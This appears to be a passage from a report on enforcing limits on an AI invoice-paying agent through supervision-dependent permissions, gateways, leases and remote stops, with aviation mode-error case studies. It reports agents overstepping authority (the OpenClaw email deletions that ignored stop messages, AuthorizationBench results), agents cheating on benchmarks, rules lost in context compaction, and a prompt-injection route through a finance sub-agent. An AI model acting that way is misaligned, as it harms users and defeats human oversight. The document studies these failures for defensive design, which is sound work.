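The rule's second condition is that the largest loss a single action could cause must not exceed a cap, *K*. This is necessary because an action can have a low expected loss and still risk a rare disaster. For example, an action that happens once a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing €10 million, has an expected loss of only €10 a day. With a *T* of €50, it would meet the first condition without any monitoring. The second condition does not depend on the catch rate, so better monitoring can never make an action that exceeds the cap permissible.

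Together, the two conditions meet the basic requirement of a binding link, which is that the set of permitted actions can shrink but not grow when catch rates fall.

*T* and *K* express how much the company is willing to lose, so nobody can measure them. A *T* of €50 a day comes to €12,500 over 250 working days. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that manage computer networks, proposes a similar limit, under which an agent may make a change only if the probability of breaking a policy is at most *ε*. Each operator has to calibrate *ε* for its own deployment. In the invoice rule, *T* applies separately to each kind of action, so a company with ten kinds could lose ten times *T*. The company could also cheat by relabelling one kind as several.

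Safety engineers have long worked backwards from a tolerable risk in this way. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes estimating a plant's risk and then working out how much the safety systems must reduce it. If safety depends on an operator's response, the operator counts as part of the safety system and has a failure rate like any other component.

Some recent rules for agents set a numerical limit but do not take the supervisor into account. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of limiting access by quantified risk to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Its system counts an agent's tool calls, changes and use of text during a task, and intervenes when a count exceeds the 95th percentile for earlier harmless runs of similar tasks. On the hardest of four security benchmarks, this and the system's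 other checks cut the success rate of attacks from 38.7% to 16.5% without reducing the useful work the agent did. But after each intervention the system raises the threshold by half, whether or not anyone is supervising.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses an approach from insurance instead. The agent has a reserve budget, and software charges it for each risky action based on what that action might cost. If the budget can't cover the charge, the agent has to take a safer action, such as drafting a refund for a person to approve. Chen tested this on database changes, customer refunds and records of retail and airline agents. The reserve needed to release half of the agent's authority differed by a factor of 22 between settings, so a company could not simply copy another's budget.

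### The rule applied to the invoice agent

The invoice company sets *T* at €50 a day and *K* at €10,000. It estimates the other values as follows (all invented):

| | Draft a payment | Release a payment | Change bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a day, *n* | 60 | 40 | 1 |
| Chance that one is harmful, *p* | 0.01 | 0.002 | Not needed |
| Average loss, *L* | €5 | €3,000 | Not needed |
| Expected loss a day with no monitoring | €3 | €240 | Not needed |
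| Largest single loss | None until release | €10,000 | €40,000 |
| Catch rate required | None | 0.79 | Barred at any rate |

A bad draft costs about €5 of somebody's time to correct. Even if one draft in a hundred is bad, the expected loss at 60 drafts a day is 60 × 0.01 × €5 = €3 a day, so the agent can draft all night without anyone monitoring it.

A wrong payment is rarer, at about one every 12 or 13 working days, but much more expensive. The company assumes that forgers ask for more than ordinary suppliers, so the average loss is higher than the average payment. The expected loss is 40 × 0.002 × €3,000 = €240 a day. To reduce that to €50, the clerk has to catch at least 1 − 50/240 = 79.2% of the wrong payments. The largest possible payment, €10,000, equals the cap.

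Changing bank details fails the rule because it could cost four times the cap, so the agent loses its original permission to make two such changes a day. It can still prepare a change for the clerk to check and enter. The company could also restore the permission by limiting payments to any newly changed account to €5,000 a week. A fraudster could then take at most €10,000 in the two weeks before the real supplier noticed.

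The company should apply *K* to linked payments as well as single ones. The agent may pay one supplier up to €20,000 in seven days, so two connected forgeries could cost twice the cap. When an agent splits a refund into five smaller ones, Chen treats them as a single exposure, and the same principle would apply here.

### What happens as the clerk tires

Whether the clerk can reach 0.79 depends on the workload. Suppose the clerk sees every payment within the bank's 30-minute hold and tires as Turan assumed. The first 25 checks are then perfect, and accuracy falls by two percentage points with each further check until it reaches 20%.

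If the clerk checks only the agent's 40 payments, reliability falls from 98% on the 26th check to 70% on the 40th. The reliabilities of the last 15 checks add up to 12.6, so the average catch rate is (25 + 12.6)/40 = 0.94. The remaining expected loss is €240 × 0.06, or about €14 a day, so the agent may release payments.

Suppose a cautious manager asks the clerk to check the 60 drafts too, evenly mixed with the payments. The first 25 of these 100 checks still count in full. The next 40 add up to 23.6, and the last 35, all at the floor, add up to 7. The average falls to about 0.56. The remaining loss from payments rises to €107 a day, more than twice what the company tolerates, so under the rule the agent loses permission to release them. Checking the drafts saves at most €3 a day but adds about €92 a day to the expected loss from payments.

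The order in which the clerk checks items matters as well as the volume. Drafts can wait because they do no harm until someone releases them. A clerk who finished the day's payments before opening any drafts would still average 0.94 on the payments. If payments and drafts have to be mixed, the clerk can check up to 59 items before the average drops below the required rate.

The calculation should also include the clerk's other work, which on a normal day includes releasing 20 payments that exceed the agent's limits. If these are as tiring as the agent's 40 and are spread evenly among them, the total is 60 items and the average is 0.790, just under the required 0.792. Because every input is an estimate, that difference is too small to separate safe from dangerous. The company needs a margin, which it could create by giving some of the larger payments to a colleague.

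Testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. With that catch rate (0.136), the remaining loss would be much higher, at €207 a day. The next table compares levels of supervision, and its last column shows how many payments a day would keep the expected loss within €50 if the catch rate stayed the same.

| Supervision | Catch rate | Expected loss left from 40 payments | Payments a day within €50 |
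|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | €240 | 8 |
| As good as Anthropic's testers | 0.136 | €207 | 9 |
| Clerk checks payments and drafts | 0.56 | €107 | 18 |
| Clerk checks only payments | 0.94 | €14 | 50 (the agent's own limit) |

Eight payments a day would be tolerable with no supervision. A supervisor as good as the testers would raise that to nine, so the company would be paying a salary to allow one more payment a day.

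By contrast, HSE says engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly one time in ten, or one time in a hundred at best. A clerk with a catch rate of 0.9 would leave an expected loss of €24 a day and pass easily. The invoice company could therefore get either answer by choosing which figure to borrow. Neither figure fits its clerk, because HSE's operator can respond to an alarm while the clerk has to find the error unprompted, and Anthropic's testers were reading programming commands. The company therefore has to use its own measurements.

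The company could combine the rule with Chen's budget, deducting each payment's expected loss after supervision, instead of switching payments on or off for the whole day. Without supervision, a payment here has an expected loss of 0.002 × €3,000 = €6, so the deduction is €6 × (1 − *d*). That is €5.18 at the testers' rate and nothing while Turan's clerk is fresh. The deduction rises as the clerk tires, and once the day's €50 is used up, the remaining payments stay in draft. On Turan's curve, the clerk could supervise 53 payments before that happened.

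### Rare errors and guessed numbers

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows *p* or *L*. The company expects one wrong payment every two or three weeks, so a month's records contain perhaps one or two examples. With events this rare, an estimate of the probability can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true probability were ten times higher than the estimate, the clerk would have to catch 98% of wrong payments, and if it were ten times lower, the payments would need no monitoring.

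The company would need about 180 working days of data before it could release 40 payments a day without supervision. It would have to show that fewer than one in 2,400 payments is harmful. A common statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate after *N* error-free trials at about 3/*N*, so the company would need about 7,200 payments in a row without an error. During that time, somebody would have to catch every error, and the model's behavior and the forgers' methods would both have to stay the same.

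Chemical engineers have had the same trouble with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates how often an accident will start and how likely each safeguard is to fail. Bridges and Dowell helped invent the method. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say it gives an answer to within an order of magnitude if people follow its rules, but they complain that many users take failure rates from published lists without checking them against their own equipment. Even a site with 20 years of records may not have enough data to justify a better figure than the textbook's.

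A defender of the rule can answer that the company is guessing whether or not it writes the numbers down. A manager who lets an agent pay suppliers unsupervised has already decided that the expected loss is tolerable, but colleagues can't challenge that estimate unless they can see it. The formula also shows which guesses matter. The cap does not depend on *p*. For drafts, even if the error rate is ten times the company's estimate, the expected loss is only €30 a day and the decision stands. The estimate for payments matters far more, so the company should use a pessimistic value there and focus on improving it.

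This answer is good enough for sorting actions whose expected losses differ by large factors, such as drafts and payments. It does not justify treating a catch rate of 0.80 as safe just because the formula gives a minimum of 0.79.

### One catch rate for several kinds of error

A single value of *d* can also hide which errors the supervisor misses. Suppose 80% of the invoice agent's wrong payments come from misread invoices and cost €1,500 each, while 20% come from forgeries and cost €9,000 each. The average loss is still €3,000. The clerk catches 95% of the misreadings but only 20% of the forgeries.

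The clerk's overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80, which passes. The rule would put the remaining loss at €48 a day. But the clerk mostly misses the expensive errors, and adding up the two kinds separately gives:

| Kind of error | Expected loss a day with no monitoring | Catch rate | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread invoice | €96 | 0.95 | €4.80 |
| Forged invoice | €144 | 0.20 | €115.20 |
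| Total | €240 | 0.80 of errors | €120 |

The true remaining loss is more than twice the tolerated amount. The rule can account for this if the company calculates a line for each kind of error and compares the total with *T*. The table also shows where to spend money, since perfect attention to misreadings would save less than €5 a day and phoning suppliers about suspicious invoices could save far more.

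*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about checking a language model's answers when reviewers have limited time. It argues that reviewers should prioritise answers by how likely each one is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters and how long it takes to check. On the paper's benchmark, this ranking nearly tied with a ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers, and did better on another. The advantage depended on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could act on, so this result is modest support. The underlying point is still hard to dispute, because showing the clerk a high-risk forgery achieves nothing if the clerk has no means of recognising it.

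Each kind of error given a separate line needs its own error rate, loss and catch rate, and the company has even less data on forged invoices than on wrong payments in general. A small company can probably estimate these figures for at most two or three kinds of error, chosen because the clerk would catch them in different ways.

### Reviewers hired to unlock permissions

If an agent gets more permissions when it has more human supervision, the company has a reason to make the supervision look stronger than it is. It might hire someone cheap to sit in front of the approval screen, or name a busy accountant as the reviewer for six agents. The agent would then have permission to make payments that nobody reads before they go out.

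The rule as written doesn't reward this, because a reviewer who catches nothing adds nothing to *d*. If the new reviewer catches errors, the company has added real supervision and the agent should have the wider scope. But this defence works only if somebody measures the catch rate under ordinary conditions. Bridges and colleagues argue that a human response must be tested and documented before it counts as a safeguard, and report that most of the companies they deal with have no programme for testing it.

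*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends several controls that would make it easier to spot reviewers who check work in name only. An organisation should set the largest review load each person can sustain, and track how long they spend on each item, how often they overrule the agent and how many planted errors they find. If the load goes over the limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or get more reviewers. Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what reviewers catch at their normal workload with what they can catch given enough time. At the invoice company, a large gap would mean that the clerk knows how to do the job but has too much to review.

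They add that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its tools or reverse its work. If a junior clerk correctly identifies a forged invoice but needs an absent manager's approval to block it, the payment still goes out after 30 minutes and counts as uncaught.

Adding a second reviewer can also inflate the figures. Two clerks who each catch 60% of wrong payments would together catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% if their mistakes were independent, which would be enough to let the agent make payments. Bridges and colleagues forbid that calculation for people in the same work group, and LOPA lets a team count only once in any one accident scenario. Unless the company has measured the two clerks together, it should assume they catch 60% as a pair, which leaves an expected loss of €96 a day.

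These rules don't prevent a manager from rigging the tests by planting only obvious errors or warning the clerk when to expect them, and tying permissions to the results creates a reason to do so. The person who runs the tests, like the person who approves the limits, therefore shouldn't benefit when the agent clears more invoices.

### Actions that no monitoring should unlock

Some designs forbid certain actions regardless of how closely a person monitors the agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes controls for agents that manage servers. An agent needs a person's approval to change a live system. The software blocks any deletion there, with no option for approval. Deletions need only approval on the systems that developers use for testing.

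Such bans make sense because a catch rate below 100% means that some harmful actions get through, and for a few actions even one is unacceptable. People may also approve a destructive command by habit, which a ban prevents because the system never asks them. Chen makes a related argument about commitments to outsiders, such as an email to a customer or a filed legal document. A company can estimate the loss from a bad refund, but its power to undo an obligation to a third party "cannot be priced at any budget". Software following Chen's scheme passes these actions to a person.

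The cap *K* already acts as a ban of this kind, since no catch rate can lift it. Chen similarly keeps the limit for small payments fixed however large the agent's budget is, so that a rich company can't relabel big refunds as minor ones. But *K* is in euros, and the company couldn't justify putting a euro figure on some harms. For example, reading employees' medical notes might cost the company nothing, and the formula would then let the agent read them with no monitoring.

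The objection is right, and the rule needs a list of forbidden actions that software checks before doing any arithmetic. An action that is not on the list has to pass the cap before the company compares the action's expected loss with *T*. For the invoice agent, the list would start with actions it already has no means of taking, such as opening payroll records.

The list should stay short, because forbidding the agent to take an action does not make that action safe. Somebody still has to change suppliers' bank details, and a forged email can fool a clerk too, so the company could still lose the same €40,000. The company does gain a person who can phone the supplier and be held responsible for the decision, whereas an AI, as Reid and colleagues note, cannot be held responsible. If the clerk copies the agent's prepared change into the register without phoning, the company gives up the convenience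 of automation without reducing the risk.

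## Enforcing the limits and responding when supervision lapses

The invoice company now knows what catch rate its clerk must reach before the agent may release payments. Adding that rule to the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, would be easiest, but the prompt can't block a payment request. Even with the instruction "Release payments only while the clerk is checking them" in place, the model could still request a payment while the clerk isn't checking. Whether it follows the instruction each time could also depend on the rest of its input, which includes the invoices, the results of earlier tool calls and emails from strangers.

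### An inbox that lost its rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison reproduced. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This time the agent deleted hundreds of emails, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports.

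Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone. Her screenshot shows messages sent from 6:00 to 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept running commands. She had to run to the host computer and shut down the agent's processes. Speakers at a telecoms conference in Barcelona discussed the case a few days later (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

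Yue blamed context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so when a long session nears that limit, the program around the model replaces the history with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she said the summary left out her instruction. She hadn't ruled out other causes, because she had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions from the agent's settings and thought she might have missed one. Afterwards the agent told her it had saved the rule to its memory, but a saved memory is also just text that the model reads.

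Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a small open model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, when a message told it to continue but authorised no deletions, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the rule (37%). When the researchers restated the rule after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

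Stronger models also lose rules when their conversations are summarized. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one rule and the tenth about two, although the agents had been told to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7. In 44 real programming sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requests for features but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer what it is building from its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

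Not every violation happens because the agent has lost the rules. The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, when the full rules were still in the agent's context.

Developers can reduce the loss by storing users' constraints separately and adding them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues built a tool that does this, and it preserved more than 90% of the constraints. This is worth doing, but the model can still violate the constraints after they are restored.

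### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within their instructions when nothing else restrains them. On their October 2026 benchmark, AuthorizationBench, agents reportedly acted outside their authority 19.2% of the time.

The researchers used news reports, forums, research and legal documents to collect 44 cases in which an agent had overstepped. They turned these into 44 tasks and added 242 variations. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as finishing, and one or more actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. The test environment deliberately leaves such actions possible.

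Four models attempted all 286 tasks: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each ran at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. Another model judged the results, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). Success at the task made almost no difference either, as agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A company that screens its emails for attacks would therefore still see much of the overstepping.

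Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the rate in everyday work could be much lower. On the other hand, the benchmark counts only the violations its designers listed, and its tasks are too short to show what happens over a long session.

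Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't, though this doesn't prove that consulting caused the difference. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas people in Yan's experiment who had to approve every action let 40% of the overreach through.

### Putting the limits outside the model

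The company can enforce its limits by controlling how the agent's requests are handled. To do this, it needs to give the agent its own account. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the bank can't tell which of them released a payment, and the company can't block the agent without also blocking the clerk. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, recommend that an organisation keep a record of each agent's owner, tools and authority. They also distinguish suspending an agent from deleting it, so that the evidence of what it did survives.

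Second, the agent's credentials, which show that it may use a service, should be narrow and expire soon. The simplest kind, a fixed key, works for anyone who holds it until somebody cancels it. A token can expire and can be limited to one type of operation, but the usual limits are coarse. Permission to send email, for example, doesn't restrict who receives it. The invoice agent could keep a standing credential for drafting and receive one for releasing payments only when needed. Even then, if the clerk goes home just after a one-hour token is issued, the agent can use it unsupervised for the rest of the hour.

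A check on every tool call closes that gap. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker describes a gateway, a conventional program through which all of an agent's requests must pass. The network blocks every other route, so the agent can't go around it. In his example, the gateway lets one named agent issue refunds below 500, whatever its prompt or memory contains. This rule would need a second one to limit the number of refunds. Brooker works for Amazon Web Services, which sells such a gateway, but the design doesn't depend on its product.

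The company has to choose where to put the check. Surapani and colleagues compare six places. They find that a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check at the service is hard to bypass but can often identify only whose credential is being used. The invoice company can use both, with its gateway checking the payment limits and whether the clerk is supervising, and the bank separately enforcing the €10,000 ceiling and the daily total.

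Hong and colleagues compared agents that had the rules only in their prompt with agents that also had such checks. With GPT-4o and GPT-5, both now old models, the prompt-only agents broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% to 52% of ordinary tasks, and in 62% to 78% of tasks where a simulated user tried to manipulate them. The checks necessarily reduced these rates to zero, because they reject every call that breaks an enforceable rule. Agents with the checks also completed at least as many tasks as those without. GPT-5's success rate as an in-car assistant rose from 59% to 72%, possibly because the agent received an explanation with each refusal and could try again.

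The company can't always reverse an action on a third-party service, so it should also stage the agent's writes. The agent places a payment in a queue, and a separate program with its own credential sends it to the bank, where a 30-minute hold serves as a second stage.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent remotely. Yue typed her stop messages into the conversation, so they worked only if the agent acted on them. A stop button on the clerk's phone should instead make the gateway suspend the agent's credentials. The model may keep requesting payments, but none will go through. Stopping should take one tap and restarting should require a login, because an accidental stop usually does far less harm than an accidental start.

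| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Nothing | The model may lose, misread or ignore it | Almost none |
| Separate identity | The company can tell the agent from the clerk and suspend it alone | The agent can misuse its own permissions | Keeping a register of agents |
| Narrow, expiring credential | The agent can't use other services, or this one after expiry | Misuse before expiry | Issuing and renewing credentials |
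| Check on every call | No call that breaks a written rule gets through | Harmful calls that break no rule | Writing and maintaining rules, and a short delay |
| Staged write | A mistake stays reversible until the last stage | Mistakes nobody looks for in time | Delay to every payment |
| Remote stop control | No new action after the gateway receives the signal | Actions already completed | Some unnecessary stops |

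These guarantees depend on the software working and the agent having no other route to its tools. The gateway should refuse payments when it can't reach the records it needs. The check on every call matters most for a binding link because it can take into account whether anyone is supervising when each payment is made.

### A lease that the clerk's attention renews

The gateway needs to detect whether supervision is still happening. It can grant the permission to release payments as a lease, which expires after a few minutes unless the clerk renews it by showing that they are paying attention. If the lease expires, the agent falls back to a narrower scope and the software sends a takeover request. If nobody responds, the agent stops safely. This design adapts the sequence of warnings, takeover requests and minimum risk manoeuvres in the UN driving rules.

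Some agent systems already have some of the mechanisms needed to enforce these limits. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats each delegation to an agent as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", and evaluates them whenever the agent makes a request. Another condition could be "the clerk has checked a payment in the last five minutes". Surapani and colleagues describe Progent, which can refuse a risky call or substitute a safer one, and BlockA2A, which can revoke an agent's permissions while it is running. The security agent designed by Kang and colleagues falls back to proposing actions when its information is out of date. The idea of making the supervisor's own behaviour a condition of the permission comes from driving.

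A click doesn't show that the clerk has looked at a payment, so suppose the clerk has to renew the lease by opening the original invoice and typing the last four digits of the account number printed on it. The software compares these with the account number on the payment. This adds little work, since a clerk who checks the payment properly has to read the account number on the invoice anyway.

Nobody should have to supervise payments all day, so the agent can release its 40 payments in four batches of ten, one payment every two minutes. The clerk then supervises for about 20 minutes at a time, or 80 minutes a day.

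The length of the lease follows from how long a payment remains reversible. The four periods below must fit within the bank's hold, *D*:

*a* + *ℓ* + *w* + *c* ≤ *D*

- *a* is the longest that a released payment may have waited for a check when the clerk renews the lease.
- *ℓ* is the length of the lease.
- *w* is the time allowed for someone to answer the takeover request.
- *c* is the time the software needs to withdraw payments from the bank.

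The company sets these at 10, 5, 10 and 5 minutes, which add up to the 30 minutes available. In the worst case, the clerk walks away just after renewing the lease, with one payment already 10 minutes old. When the takeover request runs out, the software still has five minutes to withdraw that payment.

If the bank held payments for only 20 minutes, the company would have to either shorten these periods or drop the takeover request and withdraw payments as soon as the lease lapsed. If the bank sent payments instantly, no lease would be short enough, and the clerk would have to approve each payment before its release.

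### A lapse during a batch of payments

One afternoon, a phone call distracts the clerk four minutes into a batch.

| Time | What happens | State of the ten payments |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The clerk checks the first draft against its invoice, which starts the lease. The agent releases payment 1. | 1 released, 9 drafts |
| 14:02 | The agent releases payment 2. | 2 released, 8 drafts |
| 14:04 | The clerk checks payment 2, which renews the lease until 14:09, and then answers the phone. The agent releases payment 3. | 3 released (1 unchecked), 7 drafts |
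| 14:06 | The agent releases payment 4. | 4 released (2 unchecked), 6 drafts |
| 14:08 | The agent releases payment 5. The clerk's screen warns that the lease has a minute left. | 5 released (3 unchecked), 5 drafts |
| 14:09 | The lease lapses. The gateway stops accepting releases and sends a takeover request to the clerk and a named deputy. | No change |
| 14:10 | The agent tries to release payment 6. The gateway refuses and gives the reason, and the agent returns to drafting. | No change |
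| 14:14 | The software repeats the request and also phones the deputy. | No change |
| 14:19 | Nobody has taken over. The software suspends the agent and asks the bank to withdraw payments 3, 4 and 5. | 2 released, 3 being withdrawn, 5 drafts |
| 14:20 | The bank confirms. The software marks the three invoices as unpaid again. | 2 released, 8 drafts |

The bank sends payments 1 and 2 at 14:30 and 14:32 because the clerk has checked both. It would have sent payment 3 at 14:34, so the software had 15 minutes to spare.

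A separate program carries out the safe stop, so it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. The program uses a credential that can withdraw payments but not release them. If the lease lapses while a payment request is on its way to the bank, the program must first check with the bank whether the request arrived. If the answer is unclear, it should assume the payment was released. Each payment also needs a unique reference that the bank will accept only once, or a restart could cause the same invoice to be paid twice.

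The deputy could have prevented the stop by taking over before 14:19, but tapping "accept" should not be enough to take over. The software would show the deputy the three unchecked payments, in the order the bank will send them, and start a new lease only after the deputy had checked them. When the clerk returns to the desk, they also start by checking payments 3, 4 and 5. After a second safe stop on the same day, the software could allow only the finance manager to restart the agent, much as Regulation 171 keeps a car's assistance off until the driver restarts the engine.

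Withdrawing the three payments is reasonable even though they are probably fine. The company estimates an expected loss of €6 per unchecked payment, or €18 for all three, which is well within its €50 daily limit. But that estimate assumes that harmful payments are no more likely during a lapse than at any other time. A fraudster who knew the company's routine could phone the clerk just as a forged invoice came up for payment. Withdrawing the payments also does little harm if the clerk can release them an hour later.

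### Where the arrangement can break down

If the clerk doesn't return until the next day, a late payment might incur a penalty or hold up a delivery. The company could let the software leave some payments in place when a delay would cost more than the expected loss, but the due date should come from the purchase order, not the invoice, which could be forged.

Other tasks can't be stopped safely partway through, so a lapsed lease may do more harm than the lapse in supervision. An agent stopped while moving supplier records to a new system could leave half of them in the old one, and the next payment might use an outdated account number. Hart raised the same concern about cars that stop in a traffic lane. The company can have the agent prepare the new records as a copy and switch over in one step. If that isn't possible, the gateway should allow the task to start only when the clerk has committed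 to staying until it ends.

The four-digit check also can't prove that the clerk is paying attention. The clerk can copy the number from a forged invoice as easily as from a real one, and after a few weeks may type the digits without reading anything else on the page. The check can show that someone opened the invoice, so the lease is better at detecting an absent clerk than an inattentive one. To learn whether the clerk notices bad payments, the company still needs planted errors, which have to be rare and so can't be used to renew a lease every five minutes. The catch rate from planted errors determines what the agent may do under the clerk's supervision, and the gateway uses the lease to check whether the clerk is there. If the clerk misses a planted error, the company could end the lease early and ask someone else to take over.

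The lease can also lapse while a clerk is doing exactly what the company wants. A clerk who spends seven minutes on a suspicious invoice, for example, would lose the lease after five. The screen should offer a button that pauses the batch while the clerk investigates. Pausing doesn't extend the bank's deadline, so the software must still withdraw any payment that nobody has checked in time. Frequent false lapses would make staff look for ways around the system. Surapani and colleagues warn that repeated requests for authorisation lead to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" settings, which would turn the lease back into a permanent permission.

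Sub-agents can keep permissions that the main agent has lost. Many agents hand parts of a task to other agents, sometimes with separate credentials. Surapani and colleagues give an example that could apply to the invoice company. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a hidden request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a sub-agent that handles finance but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts its call.

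A lapse creates the same problem even without an attacker. If the main agent started a sub-agent at 14:05 and gave it a one-hour token, the sub-agent could keep releasing payments until 15:05, even though the main agent's lease lapsed at 14:09. Ibrahim and Li require authority to narrow at each step of a delegation, and their system checks the current chain of delegations whenever an agent makes a request. If the gateway works this way, ending the main agent's lease also ends every permission that depends on it. This adds a lookup to each call, and it doesn't work for any tool that accepts a token without checking with the gateway.

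Scheduled actions need the same treatment. Suppose a sub-agent instructs the bank at 14:05 to make a payment on Friday. Suspending every agent at 14:19 won't cancel that instruction, because the bank no longer needs any of them to carry it out. The company should either bar its agents from scheduling payments or keep scheduled payments in its own queue, where the gateway can check for a valid lease on the day they are due.

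## Making sure the supervisor knows which mode is in force

On the afternoon when a phone call distracted the clerk, the invoice agent's permissions changed three times in 19 minutes. It began to pay, fell back to drafting and then stopped. Each change could have caused mode confusion, so the rule could cause the lapse it is meant to prevent.

Aviation has decades of experience with this problem, because modern autopilots have many modes and switch between some of them without a command from the pilot. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to people misidentifying the current mode, not understanding what it does, or being unable to predict what will happen next.

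### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the flight management system, which can fly an airliner along a planned route from take-off to landing. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots of the Boeing 737-300 at one airline, and 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% said it still had modes or features they didn't understand. In 28 of the pilots' incident reports, the system had changed mode without a command, most often to protect the aircraft's airspeed during a climb or descent.

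Pilots who had experienced a bad surprise may have been more likely to reply, so the survey can't show how common such gaps are. Sarter and Woods therefore also tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 who had flown the aircraft in regular service and 6 who were finishing their training on it. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers included tasks that would expose a misunderstanding of the modes, and asked questions during quiet stretches.

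Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but unusual events went much worse:

- Asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out a necessary step. They would have pulled the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, which would then have pushed them forward again.
- Only five knew at what altitude the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available.
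- When the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the final descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice. On the display they were looking at, the only sign was that some symbols disappeared.

One comment after the session was "I never knew that I did not know this." The scenario packed rare events into an hour, so these failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary flights, but they show that people can work smoothly with automation for years without understanding it. A clerk who has supervised the invoice agent for a year may similarly not know what happens when the lease lapses.

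Sarter and Woods also noticed that when a system changes modes by itself, a person can make a mode error by doing nothing. In a word processor, by contrast, the error happens when the user types a command meant for another mode. Sarter's *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks* reviewed 20 years of research on mode errors and named poor feedback and inadequate mental models among the main causes.

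### Two accidents

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. A320 pilots used the same control to set a descent as either an angle or a rate, and a button switched between the two. The approach called for an angle of 3.3 degrees. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* describes the crew as trying to enter "-3.3" without noticing which mode was active. In rate mode, the display showed hundreds of feet per minute, so the digits 33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

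The correct descent rate was about 800 feet per minute. The aircraft struck the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at about 4,300, according to RVS's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*.

The pilots most likely confused angle with rate, but this has not been proven. In its *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993), the French commission concluded that the autopilot was "almost certainly" in the mode that uses a rate. The commission could not rule out a faulty button or a corrupted value, though it considered a malfunction very improbable, according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*. The commission's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993) notes that the French aviation authority warned airlines within a month of the crash that pilots could confuse the two modes.

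The pilots had less than a minute to notice the error, and both were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) found that the co-pilot should have announced a change of mode six times in the last part of the flight and never did. People in such situations explain away whatever doesn't fit their mental picture, which the report describes as "spectacularly resistant to discordant inputs".

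The pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214 misunderstood what a mode did as they approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Their Boeing 777 was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode that takes the aircraft to a preset altitude. That altitude was above them, so the aircraft began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. In HOLD, the autothrottle leaves the throttles where the pilot put them and stops controlling speed.

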